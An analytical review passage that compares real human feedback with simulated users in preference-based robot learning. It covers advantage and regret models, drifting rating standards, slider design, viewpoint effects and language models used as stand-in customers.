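Participants tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise. On a bar from −1 to 1, the "bad" and "alright" groups are 0.56 apart, which is more than one and a half times the noise level in the slider pilot. The difference between the "bad" group and each of the others was statistically significant, though the paper doesn't report the number of participants. Adding random noise to a simulated user can't reproduce this pattern, because the error depends on what the learner did earlier and pushes most people in the same direction.

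MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people score an action by its advantage, which is the value of the action minus the value of what the learner would normally do in that situation:

advantage = value of this action − average value of the learner's current behaviour

Suppose the bad route is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 8. Taking the detour then has an advantage of 4 for the bad dog, 0 for the alright dog and −2 for the good dog. This explains why people reward steps that are improvements, and why trainers give less praise once the learner has mastered something, since doing the usual thing has an advantage of zero.

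But the formula doesn't fit the "alright" group. These participants saw the dog behave as it always had, so they should have scored the step at about 0. Instead, they clearly punished the dog, and their average score was the lowest of the three groups, though not significantly lower than the "good" group's. They may have lost patience with a dog that wasn't improving. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people take past behaviour into account, but weaker evidence that they calculate an advantage.

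MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm, COACH, on this idea. One of them used it to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned only three of the five and tended to forget earlier lessons. The only trainer was an expert who knew how the algorithm interpreted feedback, so the test shows what COACH can do with expert feedback but not how ordinary people give scores.

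Later work has considered treating feedback as an advantage but has not settled on that formula. Yu and colleagues calculated how closely their workers' answers followed the advantage and two other quantities that learning algorithms use, and found no significant difference between scores and good-or-bad answers for any of the three. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) note that treating feedback as an advantage can reduce the effects of inconsistency, but they build on GUIDE, a newer method that adds people's scores directly to the reward.

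Memory may matter less when people don't expect the robot to learn from them during the session. Georgiou and colleagues told participants that the robot would not adjust its behaviour during the session. A formula with no memory accounted for 84% of the variation in a typical participant's scores, although part of that comes from the easy distinction between success and failure. Wilde and colleagues asked participants to train the robot, which might encourage them to use the slider as a reward or punishment. For example, a customer who has already objected twice to the robot carrying the glass over the pan might push the marker further the third time to make her point.

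A person can compare a pair only with those she has already seen, so a moderate difference may look large after three pairs that hardly differ. To allow for this memory effect, the formula would have to replace the maximum reward gap, δ, or add a term to the reward difference. The effect would also complicate comparisons between ways of picking queries, since information gain and random querying show people different sequences of pairs.

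### Standards that drift

People's standards could also change gradually over a session. Ji and Chen looked for this in recordings of 50 people who had scored a learning program continuously, from −1 to 1, while it played three computer games. In one game, the program had to find a treasure. Ji and Chen suspected that people would reward it early on just for exploring, but later expect it to head for the treasure.

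They used an image-recognition model to arrange short clips so that similar ones lay close together, then coloured each clip by its score. Neighbouring clips often had very different scores. For one participant, they also compared pairs of nearly identical clips from different parts of the session and again found clear differences in score.

This shows that people's scores were inconsistent, but not that they drifted in a particular direction. Random errors, lapses of attention, and the typical delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds between an event and a person's response to it would produce the same result. A plot of the scores for similar clips against time would have been a better test for drift.

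Their remedy, which turns the scores into choices, provides better evidence for drift. The software takes ten consecutive scores, covering about five seconds, and compares every pair of clips among them. The clip with the higher score wins, unless the scores differ by less than 5% of the range, which counts as a tie. If someone scores two clips 0.6 and 0.2 in the first minute, and two clips just as good as those, respectively, 0.1 and −0.3 in the ninth, the scores are inconsistent, but the first clip in each pair still wins.

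When Ji and Chen removed the five-second limit and compared clips from the whole session, the program learned less well, as one would expect if standards change over time. Their method beat learning directly from the scores in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than learning directly from the scores in the treasure game, so comparing nearby clips doesn't make up for poor feedback.

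A short window doesn't always help. Yu and colleagues also tried labelling each score "good" or "bad" depending on whether it was above the average of the last 20 scores. In a run of excellent actions, this method still labels the slightly less excellent ones "bad". It did worst of all their methods, 6.07 points below STEADY.

Ji and Chen got their best results by letting models of all 50 people vote on which clip was better. Voting makes sense when everyone wants the program to find the treasure, but it wouldn't help a customer who wants milk when most people want orange juice.

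A comparison slider already has some of the protection that the five-second window provides, because the customer judges both trajectories together and by the same standard. But how far she moves the marker for a given difference can still drift, and to represent that, α in the formula would have to change from one query to the next. Ji and Chen's remedy uses the size of each difference only to identify ties and otherwise discards it, which is the information a slider adds to a choice. If α drifts a lot, the side of the bar where she puts the marker will remain a better guide than its distance from the middle.

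### Same goal, different marks

Georgiou and colleagues studied a card game called Set, in which every player has the same goal. Each card has a number, a shape, a colour and a fill. Three cards form a set if each of these features is either the same on all three or different on all three. Participants sat with a real robot that pointed at three of twelve cards, and only one combination was correct. Participants scored each attempt from 1 to 10, without instructions on how to score a wrong one.

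A wrong attempt can be nearly right in two ways. It may include one or two of the three correct cards, or the cards may follow the rule for some of the features. The researchers fitted a formula to each person's scores to see which of these affected them. For 20 participants, both did. For nine, only the number of correct cards had a reliable effect, and for seven, only the number of features that followed the rule did. Participants' interview answers matched these results.

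These differences affect the order of attempts as well as the size of the scores. Suppose one attempt has two correct cards but follows the rule for none of the features, and another has no correct cards but follows the rule for three features. Someone who counts correct cards will prefer the first, and someone who counts features will prefer the second. They would still disagree if they were asked to choose between the attempts instead of scoring them.

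The choice of scoring rule could greatly affect how well a program learned. Georgiou and colleagues used each person's fitted formula to score millions of simulated boards with eight cards. Programs trained on these scores found between 3.2% and 100% of the correct sets, compared with 1.8% for guessing. Participants who knew more about machine learning or had played Set before did not have significantly better formulas. The programs never learned from the participants' own scores, so these results show how much a rule can matter when it is applied consistently, not how well the participants would have taught a real robot.

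In the drink task, two customers may both want orange juice, carried quickly behind the pan. One bases her rating mostly on whether the robot brings the right drink, and the other mostly on whether it takes a safe route. The slider formula will therefore give them different weights. If these weights reflect only how each customer rates, and not what she would accept as second best, the robot will make the wrong compromise when the juice runs out. A more realistic simulated user would have one set of weights for what she wants and another for how she rates, but the robot couldn't tell the two sets apart from slider answers alone.

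### The design of the bar

The scales in these studies differed in how they looked and worked. The dog trainers dragged a labelled slider that started in the middle, the workers judging the button-pressing robot clicked on numbers, and the people watching the Set player typed numbers on a keyboard. Yu and colleagues left out negative numbers because they thought a minus sign would encourage people to divide their scores into good and bad. None of these studies compared different layouts of the same scale, so they can't show how much the layout affected the results.

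The slider formula ignores layout, which likely affects people's answers. Suppose people tend to move the marker only 80% of the distance they should. If the marker starts in the middle, a correct answer of 0.6 becomes 0.48. The robot can correct for this by estimating a higher α, as long as the value it needs is not above 1. If the marker starts at the left end, the same habit turns 0.6 into 0.28, and a customer with no preference stops at −0.2. The robot will infer that she slightly prefers the trajectory on the left. No value of α can fix that, so the formula would need an extra term for the starting position.

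If the slider starts in the middle and the interface accepts an answer without any movement, skipped queries look like ties. The formula would then need a separate probability of not answering.

Labels and tick marks could lead people to choose a marked position over the one that best fits their preference. If the bar has marks at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a customer always picks the nearest one, her answer can be off by up to 0.25 even without random error. The formula would then have to round to the marks she uses instead of the positions the bar allows. Labels in words could also change what the distances mean. "A mild electric shock" is probably further from "do nothing" for some people than for others, and someone who hates the idea of hurting a dog may never use that end of the bar, however badly the dog behaves.

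## Do people judge robot motion by the reward the simulation assumes?

A customer could move the slider exactly as the formula prescribes and still mislead the robot if she judges the trajectories by something other than their reward. Simulated users always compare two clips by adding up the reward of every moment and favouring the clip with the higher total. Even the short-sighted teacher in B-Pref, which gives later moments more weight, ignores what would happen after the clip ends, whereas a person can see that a car is about to hit a wall.

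### Summed reward and regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. If every action has a predictable result, the formula is:

regret = best total reachable from the start of the clip − (reward earned in the clip + best total still reachable from its end)

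A clip that contains only the best moves has a regret of 0. Knox and colleagues predict a choice with the standard formula for noisy choices, but they define d as the regret of B minus the regret of A.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 point per coin and gains 50 points for reaching its goal, which ends the game. It can collect each coin only once. It starts six moves from the goal, so its best possible score is 50 − 6 = 44. In clip A, the van drives three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In clip B, it drives three moves towards the goal and collects no coins.

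| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward earned in the clip | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best reward still to come | 50 − 9 = 41 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Best possible total | 40 | 44 |
| Regret | 44 − 40 = 4 | 44 − 44 = 0 |

Clip A has the higher summed reward, but clip B has the lower regret. A simulated user that compares summed rewards would choose A 88% of the time, while one that compares regrets would choose A 2% of the time.

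Knox and colleagues give a starker example, in which one car is speeding towards a brick wall when the clip ends and another escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher summed reward because it has lost no points yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

Regret resembles the advantage that MacGlashan and colleagues proposed for the virtual dog, except that regret measures behaviour against the best possible behaviour instead of the learner's usual behaviour.

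The two accounts agree when both trajectories start in the same place and run until the task is over. No reward is then left to come, and the best possible total from the start is the same for both, so it cancels out when they are compared. The drink task probably meets these conditions because the robot finishes serving the drink, but the driving simulation probably doesn't, because the car is still on the road when the trajectory ends. A real passenger might mark down a trajectory that ends with the car closing in fast on another car, even if its features up to that point look good.

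Judging by regret is also more demanding. Knox and colleagues point out that their formula assumes people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely when they don't know the task well, such as when a customer is answering their first few queries.

### Teaching people to judge by a chosen rule

Researchers can change the robot's formula to suit people, or try to get people to answer as the formula assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on the second approach, and a later version adds two follow-ups.

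Participants learned a delivery game like the one above that also has sheep, which end the game and deduct 50 points. They then compared pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. Because the researchers had taught everyone the same rewards, a form of assigned preference, they could calculate which clip ranked higher under each account.

In the first experiment, one group saw each clip with its summed reward, another saw each clip with its regret, and a control group saw only the clips. Nobody told participants to use the numbers.

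In the second, one group learned to calculate the "score so far", which is the summed reward. Another learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which ranks clips by regret when the clips start in the same place. Both groups practised on 12 pairs with feedback. The researchers also warned the summed-reward group against choosing a path just because it looked promising for later.

The third experiment changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

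The table shows how often people chose the clip that an account favoured, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that account.

| Method | People per group | Match with summed reward | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
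| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Regret matched more answers than summed reward in all four control groups. In the training experiment, the control group had seen the "score so far" while learning the game and had never heard of regret, yet regret still matched 15 percentage points more of their answers. Part of this gap may come from ties, since two short clips can easily earn equal rewards, and summed reward then doesn't predict which one people will prefer. Still, these results give good reason to doubt that people consider only what happens within a clip.

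Steering people towards summed reward changed their answers a lot, probably because they weren't already judging that way. Steering them towards regret worked when the numbers were on screen and when people had trained on the same game, but rewording the question had no reliable effect.

The gains in the first experiment may be partly due to the groups judging different mixes of pairs. In the summed-reward group, 46% of the pairs included a clip that ended early, compared with 21% in the control group, usually because the van had reached its goal. These pairs are easy to judge when the clips differ by about 50 points. The second and third experiments avoided this problem by giving every group the same 500 pairs.

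Those later experiments also have weaknesses. Besides being trained, the training groups answered a different question from the control group, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the results show the combined effect of the training and the instructions. The statistical tests treat every answer as independent, even though each person gave about 50 and each group had only nine or ten people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment for failing checks of attention or understanding, so the results apply to people who understood the game well.

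In the first follow-up, participants trained on the delivery game and then judged clips from a game about a spaceship. People trained to count only summed reward carried that habit into the new game, but training in regret made no difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people. The regret group did find it harder to focus, but their average was 2.4 on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"), which is weak evidence of exhaustion. They also rated themselves worse at the calculation, at 4.6 out of 7 against 6.0. Another explanation in the paper is that the control group already judged mostly by regret, so training could change little.

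The second follow-up added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so a good outcome could come from luck rather than good decisions. Neither of the two new wordings of the question reliably had its intended effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues meant one of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to make people judge by expected outcomes, but it brought their answers significantly closer to regret, which in this game depends only on the decisions.

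### When better-fitting answers teach the robot less

Answers that fit the robot's formula usually helped it learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues split each group's answers into sets of various sizes, learned a reward function from each set and counted how often a van using that function drove almost as well as possible. Showing people the numbers helped whether the software assumed summed reward or regret, and so did rewording the question. Training people in regret also helped. But when people had trained in summed reward and the software interpreted their answers that way, the van often drove badly.

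The likely cause is that comparing clips of equal length can't reveal whether the software has added the same amount to the reward for every move. Suppose it adds 2 points per move. Two three-move clips both gain 6 points, so the comparison between them doesn't change. But each move now earns 1 point instead of costing 1, and the van can collect more by driving around forever than by reaching its goal. To rule this out, the software needs pairs in which one clip ends early. The first experiment deliberately included many such pairs, while the training experiment, which drew the moves at random, had only 72 among its 500.

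To test this explanation, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 pairs in which one clip reaches the goal early, and used a formula instead of people to answer them. The van then drove well more often. Learning based on regret hardly changed when they added the same pairs, so the improvement did not come simply from having more data. Simulated users who compare summed rewards would leave the same gap, however consistently they answered.

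*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the opposite mismatch, in which people judge by regret but the robot assumes summed reward. The robot then learns roughly how much each action falls short of the best one and treats that as its reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest this is one reason the summed-reward formula worked well with preferences from people trained to judge by regret. Treating this shortfall as reward could cause problems if the surroundings change, because a penalty for turning left, for example, may only reflect where the goal was.

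### Does training change the preference?

If researchers teach people how to answer, they may measure the effect of their own instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't try to change what people value, only how people turn those values into answers. They also argue that no interface is neutral. People sometimes change their answers when they know that a system will learn from them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* that people often make up preferences on the spot.

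The reply works for the delivery game, where everyone had learned the same rewards and had no earlier preference for the training to distort. It is much less reassuring for a customer with her own tastes, because nobody could check whether the training had changed only how she answered or also what she wanted.

Training may also have simply taught people more about the game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue against this because each group in the three main experiments fitted its own target account best, whereas a group that merely understood the game better should have fitted both accounts best. But they excluded only one of 11 people trained in regret, compared with nine of 19 in each of the other two groups. This difference could be chance, or practice with the "biggest possible final score" may have helped people understand the game.

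Participants also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. The average was 6.3 out of 7 for regret but only 4.2 for summed reward. People trained in summed reward could evidently follow the rule without fully agreeing with it. This supports the claim that training can change people's answers without changing their opinions, but it also means that their answers no longer showed which clip they thought was better. For example, a customer following the summed-reward rule would have to approve a clip that ends just before her glass tips over.

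Judging by the payments, training also lengthened a session from about 15 minutes to about 30, which is a lot to ask of someone who will answer ten slider queries.

### When the higher-scoring motion looks worse

People may reject a high-scoring motion even when they can see its score. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, asked five volunteers to help train a simulated robot arm to open a window. The volunteers saw two clips side by side, each with its total reward above it, and pressed an arrow key to choose the better one. The instructions were to avoid ties and to treat the totals only as a guide for close calls.

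Cao and colleagues give an example comparison and report that most volunteers preferred the lower-reward clip in comparisons like it. They explain that a motion can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. The reward depends only on how near the hand is to the handle and how far the window is open, so it includes no penalty for clumsiness.

The paper gives no counts, so the finding doesn't show how often people disagree with the reward. The totals on the screen also make it hard to say what people would have chosen without them. If the totals had any effect, they probably pulled people towards the higher-scoring clip, so the volunteers would have rejected it even more often without them. But the volunteers had heard that the totals were only a guide, and might also have looked for reasons to overrule them.

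Regret could explain part of the result. A hand that hovers beside the handle gets more reward at each moment than one still approaching it, but a person may prefer the approach because it makes progress toward opening the window. This fits the complaint about indirect motion, but it doesn't explain why people dislike a clumsy motion that opens the window just as quickly. Explaining that requires a feature that the reward lacks.

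A simulated user that compares summed rewards would always choose the higher-scoring clip, apart from random error. If researchers used this simulated user as the standard, they would count the volunteers' answers as mistakes.

### The same motion from three viewpoints

The criteria people use to judge robot motion may also depend on how the robot is shown to them. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, 31 people compared paths of a small wheeled robot that drove past a standing person to reach a goal. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs in a virtual-reality headset, in a video from above and in a video from the standing person's position, giving 2,325 answers in total. The views and pairs appeared in random order.

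| Views compared | Same choice in both |
|---|---|
| Headset and video from above | 69.2% |
| Headset and first-person video | 68.6% |
| Video from above and first-person video | 67.0% |

The paper concludes that people's preferences changed with the interface. The agreement rates alone don't establish this, because no participant saw a pair twice in the same view. Someone who picks her favourite 81% of the time in every view would also make the same choice in two views for about 69% of the pairs. The headset and the first-person video show the robot from the same position, yet participants' choices in those two views matched no more often than in other combinations of views, so ordinary inconsistency may account for much of the disagreement.

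The direction of the disagreements is more suggestive. When people chose differently in the headset and on video, they tended to favour the shorter, straighter path in the video, sometimes one that brought the robot closer to the person. Purely random changes would not favour either kind of path on average. The researchers did not test these differences for significance because they hadn't controlled how the two paths in each pair differed.

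Participants felt more confident in their judgements with the headset than with either video. They also found it easier to express their preferences with the headset than with the first-person video, and more than 80% ranked the headset as the most useful of the three views. But no view ranked reliably higher than the others for ease of use. The study also had no correct answers to check participants' answers against, so their greater confidence does not prove that their answers were better.

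The researchers then trained a separate robot on the answers from each view and tested it in 1,000 random scenes. A fourth robot learned only from the standard task reward.

| | Headset | Video from above | First-person video | No preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the person | 1.33 m | 1.20 m | 1.28 m | 1.25 m |
| Path length | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m |
| Travel time | 9.6 s | 9.7 s | 11.0 s | 9.8 s |
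| Collisions | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |

The robot trained with the headset kept furthest from the person without taking longer. The one trained on the video from above passed closest, slightly closer than the robot that had learned nothing from people. This fits how people's choices shifted between views. But the distances differ by at most 13 centimetres, and the paper reports only one robot per view, so another round of training might change their order.

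To reproduce such an effect, a simulated user would need different weights for each view, with distance from the person counting for less in a video. More random error wouldn't reproduce it. The participants in the slider study also watched videos, so the weights the robot learned may describe how they wanted the arm to look on a screen rather than how they would want it to move beside them.

### What people notice and the robot doesn't

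The standard task reward in the viewpoint study covers reaching the goal, time, collisions, looping paths and jerky motion. It has no term for distance from the person, so whether the robot passed at 2 metres or 20 centimetres wouldn't affect the answers of a simulated user based on it. The researchers trained a neural network on people's answers and gave it the positions of both the person and the robot, so it could learn a preference about distance without a hand-defined feature.

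Cao and colleagues have a related remedy for the case where engineers can describe only part of what matters:

reward = an initial guess + a learned correction

In one example, a car has to drive around obstacles to a goal. An engineer can easily write a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for hitting something, but specifying a safe speed near an obstacle of a particular shape is much harder. A neural network learns this correction to the engineer's reward from people's choices. For the window task, the initial guess at the reward covered only the distance between the hand and the handle, so the rest had to come from the volunteers' answers.

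A learned correction is more flexible than a fixed list of features, but it requires many more answers. The five volunteers made 400 choices for one task, while the customers in the slider study answered ten queries per method. The correction also can't account for anything outside the network's inputs. If a customer dislikes motor noise and the network receives only positions and movements, it can at best learn to avoid motions that happen to be loud.

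The slider study was unlikely to reveal missing features. Participants first filled in a form that listed five factors, all of which the robot could represent. The form probably steered them towards those factors, much as the question about immediate outcomes steered people in the delivery game. A customer in a café wouldn't have that list, and might care most about how close the arm comes to her face.

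## Does the difference between simulated and real users change the results?

Differences between real people and the simulated user's formula matter only if they change what the robot learns or which method works best. For example, a customer may dislike having the arm near her face but still be happy with how the robot serves her drink, even if the robot has no feature for that distance. Researchers can test whether the differences matter by running the same learning software once with answers from people and once with answers from a program, then comparing the resulting robots.

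The robot may learn slightly less from people than from simulated users on average. It may do well with people on most tasks but fail on one. Or the method that performs best with simulated users may not perform best with people. This last outcome is the most serious, because researchers mainly use simulated users to choose between methods.

Researchers have mostly compared simulated and real users on choices between clips or ratings of single clips, so the results apply to sliders only by analogy. They also usually score the robot by the task's built-in reward, the same one that generates the simulated answers. A person who wants something slightly different will look like a poor teacher even if the robot does exactly what she asked.

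### How much does the robot lose on average?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is an early comparison of real and simulated users, covering eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then chose between pairs of clips that were each one or two seconds long. The simulated user always chose the clip with the higher reward.

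On the robot tasks, 700 answers from people typically worked as well as about 350 to 700 simulated ones. On most of the games, 5,500 answers from people did as well as 5,500 simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people did worse because the contractors made mistakes, disagreed with others working on the same game, and answered at an uneven pace, which left too many answers about similar situations. Testing with a program that answers instantly would not reveal the problem of uneven pace, which is unrelated to how people judge motion.

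These figures are rough. Each result with people comes from a single training run, while the simulated results are averages of three or five runs. One of the researchers also supplied the human answers for two of the robot tasks.

A twofold loss in usefulness would still be large enough to matter for sliders. In Wilde and colleagues' driving simulation, ten slider answers were worth about twenty soft choices. That advantage would disappear if people's slider answers were half as useful as simulated ones but their soft choices were as useful as simulated ones. It would remain if both were half as useful.

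More recent software needs far fewer answers. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) start with ten choices per task and let a program label thousands of other pairs. A neural network trained on videos of human activity turns each robot clip into a list of numbers, so that similar clips get similar lists. The program then matches new clips to the ones already judged using optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of items so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. If one clip in a new pair resembles a preferred clip and the other resembles a rejected one, the program labels the first clip as preferred.

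Luu and colleagues tested this with both simulated and human answers. Four people without a background in robotics judged the clips for the four robot-arm tasks. The human answers for walking and hopping came from an earlier public dataset.

| Task | Score with simulated answers | Score with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping, half-expert recordings | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walking, practice recordings | 66.3 | 59.4 |
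| Walking, half-expert recordings | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

(The arm tasks show the percentage of successful attempts. The others use a normalised score.)

The average loss is only about 3 points. Kharyal and colleagues also found a small gap with their rating method, R4, which learned slightly better from simulated ratings than from those of seven people who rated clips of an arm reaching for a target. The paper shows this gap in learning curves for that one task but doesn't give its size as a number.

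Their analysis of rating errors helps explain why the gap can be small. R4 compares each clip's predicted rank with its rating and penalises the squared difference. If the ratings are noisy, the expected penalty for a clip is:

expected penalty = (predicted rank − average rating)² + variance of the ratings

Here the average is over all the ratings people might give the clip. The predicted rank doesn't affect the second term, so the penalty is lowest when the predicted rank equals the average rating. Suppose clip A deserves a 3 and clip B a 2, but people are equally likely to rate each clip correctly, one too high or one too low. They will put the clips in the wrong order one time in nine, but the average ratings will still be 3 and 2, so R4 can learn the right order with enough ratings.

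But if everyone marks A down by two because it looks clumsy, its average falls to 1, and R4 will learn the wrong order however many ratings it gets. Even random errors need many answers to cancel out. In Kharyal and colleagues' study, each participant gave 100 training ratings, while the customers in the slider study answered only ten queries per method.

### Large differences on single tasks

In Luu and colleagues' results, one task accounts for more than three-quarters of the total loss. With people's answers, the score for walking from half-expert recordings fell by 17.3 points, far more than the variation between training runs would explain. The other six tasks lost less than one point on average.

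Another experiment in the paper makes this drop look worse. Luu and colleagues trained the walking robot with a reward of zero for everything, so it had no information about which behaviour was better. It scored 100.7, about 10 points more than it did with people's answers. Scores varied by 7 or 8 points between runs, so chance may explain part of this gap. Still, a researcher who had tested only simulated answers would have expected a score of 108.1 and might have ended up with a robot that did worse than one trained with a reward of zero.

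Luu and colleagues do not explain the drop. One possible cause is that a single wrong answer could affect many labels, because their method uses ten answers to label up to 10,000 other pairs for the walking and hopping tasks. Their simulated user makes no mistakes, so tests with it can't reveal this weakness.

On an eighth task, learning to hop from practice recordings, Luu and colleagues report that simulated answers were ineffective with every method they tried, even in large numbers. They therefore used people's answers throughout this task, and the robot scored 91.1. Because they give no simulated score, the table's averages exclude this task, which makes simulated users look better than they should. If the simulated score was below about 69, people's answers had the higher average across all eight tasks.

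Christiano and colleagues also saw large differences in both directions. In the game Qbert, software trained on people's answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people taught the software better than the simulated user did. Random driving rarely passes another car, so a program that only counts rewards has little to learn from. People tended to favour any progress towards passing, which fits the evidence that they consider more than what happens within a clip.

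People also did better at teaching a four-legged robot to walk. The researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. The task's own reward included a similar bonus, but it was less effective. This result therefore depends on good instructions as well as human judgement.

### Stars and choices on a cup-and-ball robot

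None of these experiments shows a different method winning with real users than with simulated ones, but another experiment, with a real robot, does. Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, compared star ratings with pairwise choices for teaching Pepper, a 1.2-metre humanoid robot, to catch a ball in a cup. Pepper held the cup, with the ball hanging from it on a string, and started from a demonstrated movement that missed.

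The 30 participants each used one form of feedback:

- With stars, the robot made ten slightly different attempts, and the participant gave each one to five stars. The software then averaged the ten movements, giving more weight to those with more stars, and used the result as its new starting point.
- With choices, the software drew a random change to the movement. The robot made one attempt with the change added and another with it subtracted. The attempt that the participant preferred became the new starting point.

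A session ended after five catches in a row or 80 attempts. Hindemith and colleagues then repeated the experiment without people, using two cameras to measure how close the ball came to the cup. They ran each method 30 times. The star method received the measured distance instead of a rating, and the choice method received whichever attempt had come closer.

| Source of feedback | Measure | Stars or distances | Choices |
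|---|---|---|---|
| People | Attempts until the first catch | 36.0 | 18.9 |
| People | Share of attempts that were catches | .18 | .30 |
| Cameras | Attempts until the first catch | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Cameras | Share of attempts that were catches | .25 | .19 |

With people, choices were significantly better on both measures. With the cameras, the star method had a significantly higher share of catches, but the difference in the first catch could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads, the reversal in the share of catches is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

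Hindemith and colleagues conclude that people were much better at giving choices than stars. The interviews support this. Several people gave five stars for a near miss at first, then gave five stars only for catches once the robot had made one. According to the paper's text, ten people did this, but its table lists six who changed their strategy. Nobody who gave choices reported changing strategy.

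The cameras removed human error, but they also gave the star method exact distances, while people could give only five different ratings. Some of the method's improvement with the cameras may therefore come from the finer scale. Rounding each distance to one of five levels would have made the test fairer.

The timing of the robot's response may also have affected people, though it makes no difference to a camera. After a person chose between two attempts, the next pair started from the preferred movement. After a star rating, the robot might make up to nine more attempts before the software used the rating. One participant gave strict ratings in the hope that the robot would change its movement, and was disappointed when it didn't.

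Participants apparently didn't notice that one method taught the robot faster. As in the slider study, better learning didn't clearly improve their opinions. Ratings of success, satisfaction, usability, workload and the robot's character did not differ significantly between the groups. On average, people who gave stars even rated the robot's success slightly higher, at 4.2 out of 5 against 3.7.

### What the reversal means for a slider

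A slider gives the customer two motions to compare, as a choice does, so she always has a reference point. But it also asks for a quantity, as a star rating does, and the meaning of that quantity can change during a session. The cup-and-ball results therefore don't show whether a slider would do better or worse than a choice.

The star method had access to more detailed information than the choice method. It performed better when that information was exact but worse with people, which shows why simulation alone can't determine which method works better for real users. The driving simulation compared a slider with soft choice under similar conditions, because the simulated drivers placed the marker almost exactly where the formula put it.

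Shifting standards should harm slider answers less than star ratings, because the customer will still usually put the marker on the side of the better trajectory. But the slider formula of Wilde and colleagues also uses the marker's distance from the middle for every answer, so their robot is only partly protected.

### Do language models make better stand-ins?

A large language model can play a customer from a written description, such as "you want orange juice and worry about the hot pan". It doesn't need a reward function and can respond in words, so it might seem more like a person than a formula does.

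Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this idea on customer service. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks, always with the same AI agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose models, completing up to 77.8%.

The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They gave more information at once and complained less when something went wrong. For example, 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Only 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

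Zhou and colleagues combined several such measures into a similarity score from 0 to 100. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small test with 50 tasks, telling one model how people behave made some of its behavior more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

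The agent succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people or users than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complex instructions. A simulated user can therefore make a system look worse as well as better.

Language models also gave overly high ratings. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale. If a model overrated a robot's final trajectory similarly, it might approve one that a customer would find mediocre.

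This study shows that simulated customers can inflate success rates, but it doesn't show that they would lead researchers to choose the wrong agent. Zhou and colleagues used one agent for the main comparison, and if simulated customers raised every agent's success rate equally, the best agent would still rank first.

All of these tasks were text conversations. To answer a slider query, a model would have to watch two robot videos, notice the differences that matter to a particular customer and decide how far to move the marker. Some researchers already use models that process images and text to judge robot behaviour. According to Luu and colleagues, the feedback from such models depends on carefully written prompts, and rewards taken directly from them are often noisy and inconsistent. These problems are a reason for caution, but they don't show how closely a model's slider answers would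 match a person's.

### When is a simulated user good enough?

The best argument for simulated users is that tests with them often favor the same method as tests with people. In both kinds of test, R4 beat an older rating method, and information gain beat volume removal.

The method of Luu and colleagues also outperformed the same software without the extra labels when a person supplied the answers for a real robot arm. With the method, the arm lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts and opened a drawer in seven of ten, compared with five of ten for each task without the labels. Ten attempts are too few to be sure of the difference, but its direction matches the simulations.

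In all these cases, the competing methods learned from the same form of answer. If people make more mistakes than the simulated user does, those mistakes affect both methods, so the same method often still performs better. The cup-and-ball study instead compared two forms of answer, as a comparison between a slider and soft choice does. A simulated user can predict the result of such a comparison only if it captures how much harder people find one form than the other.

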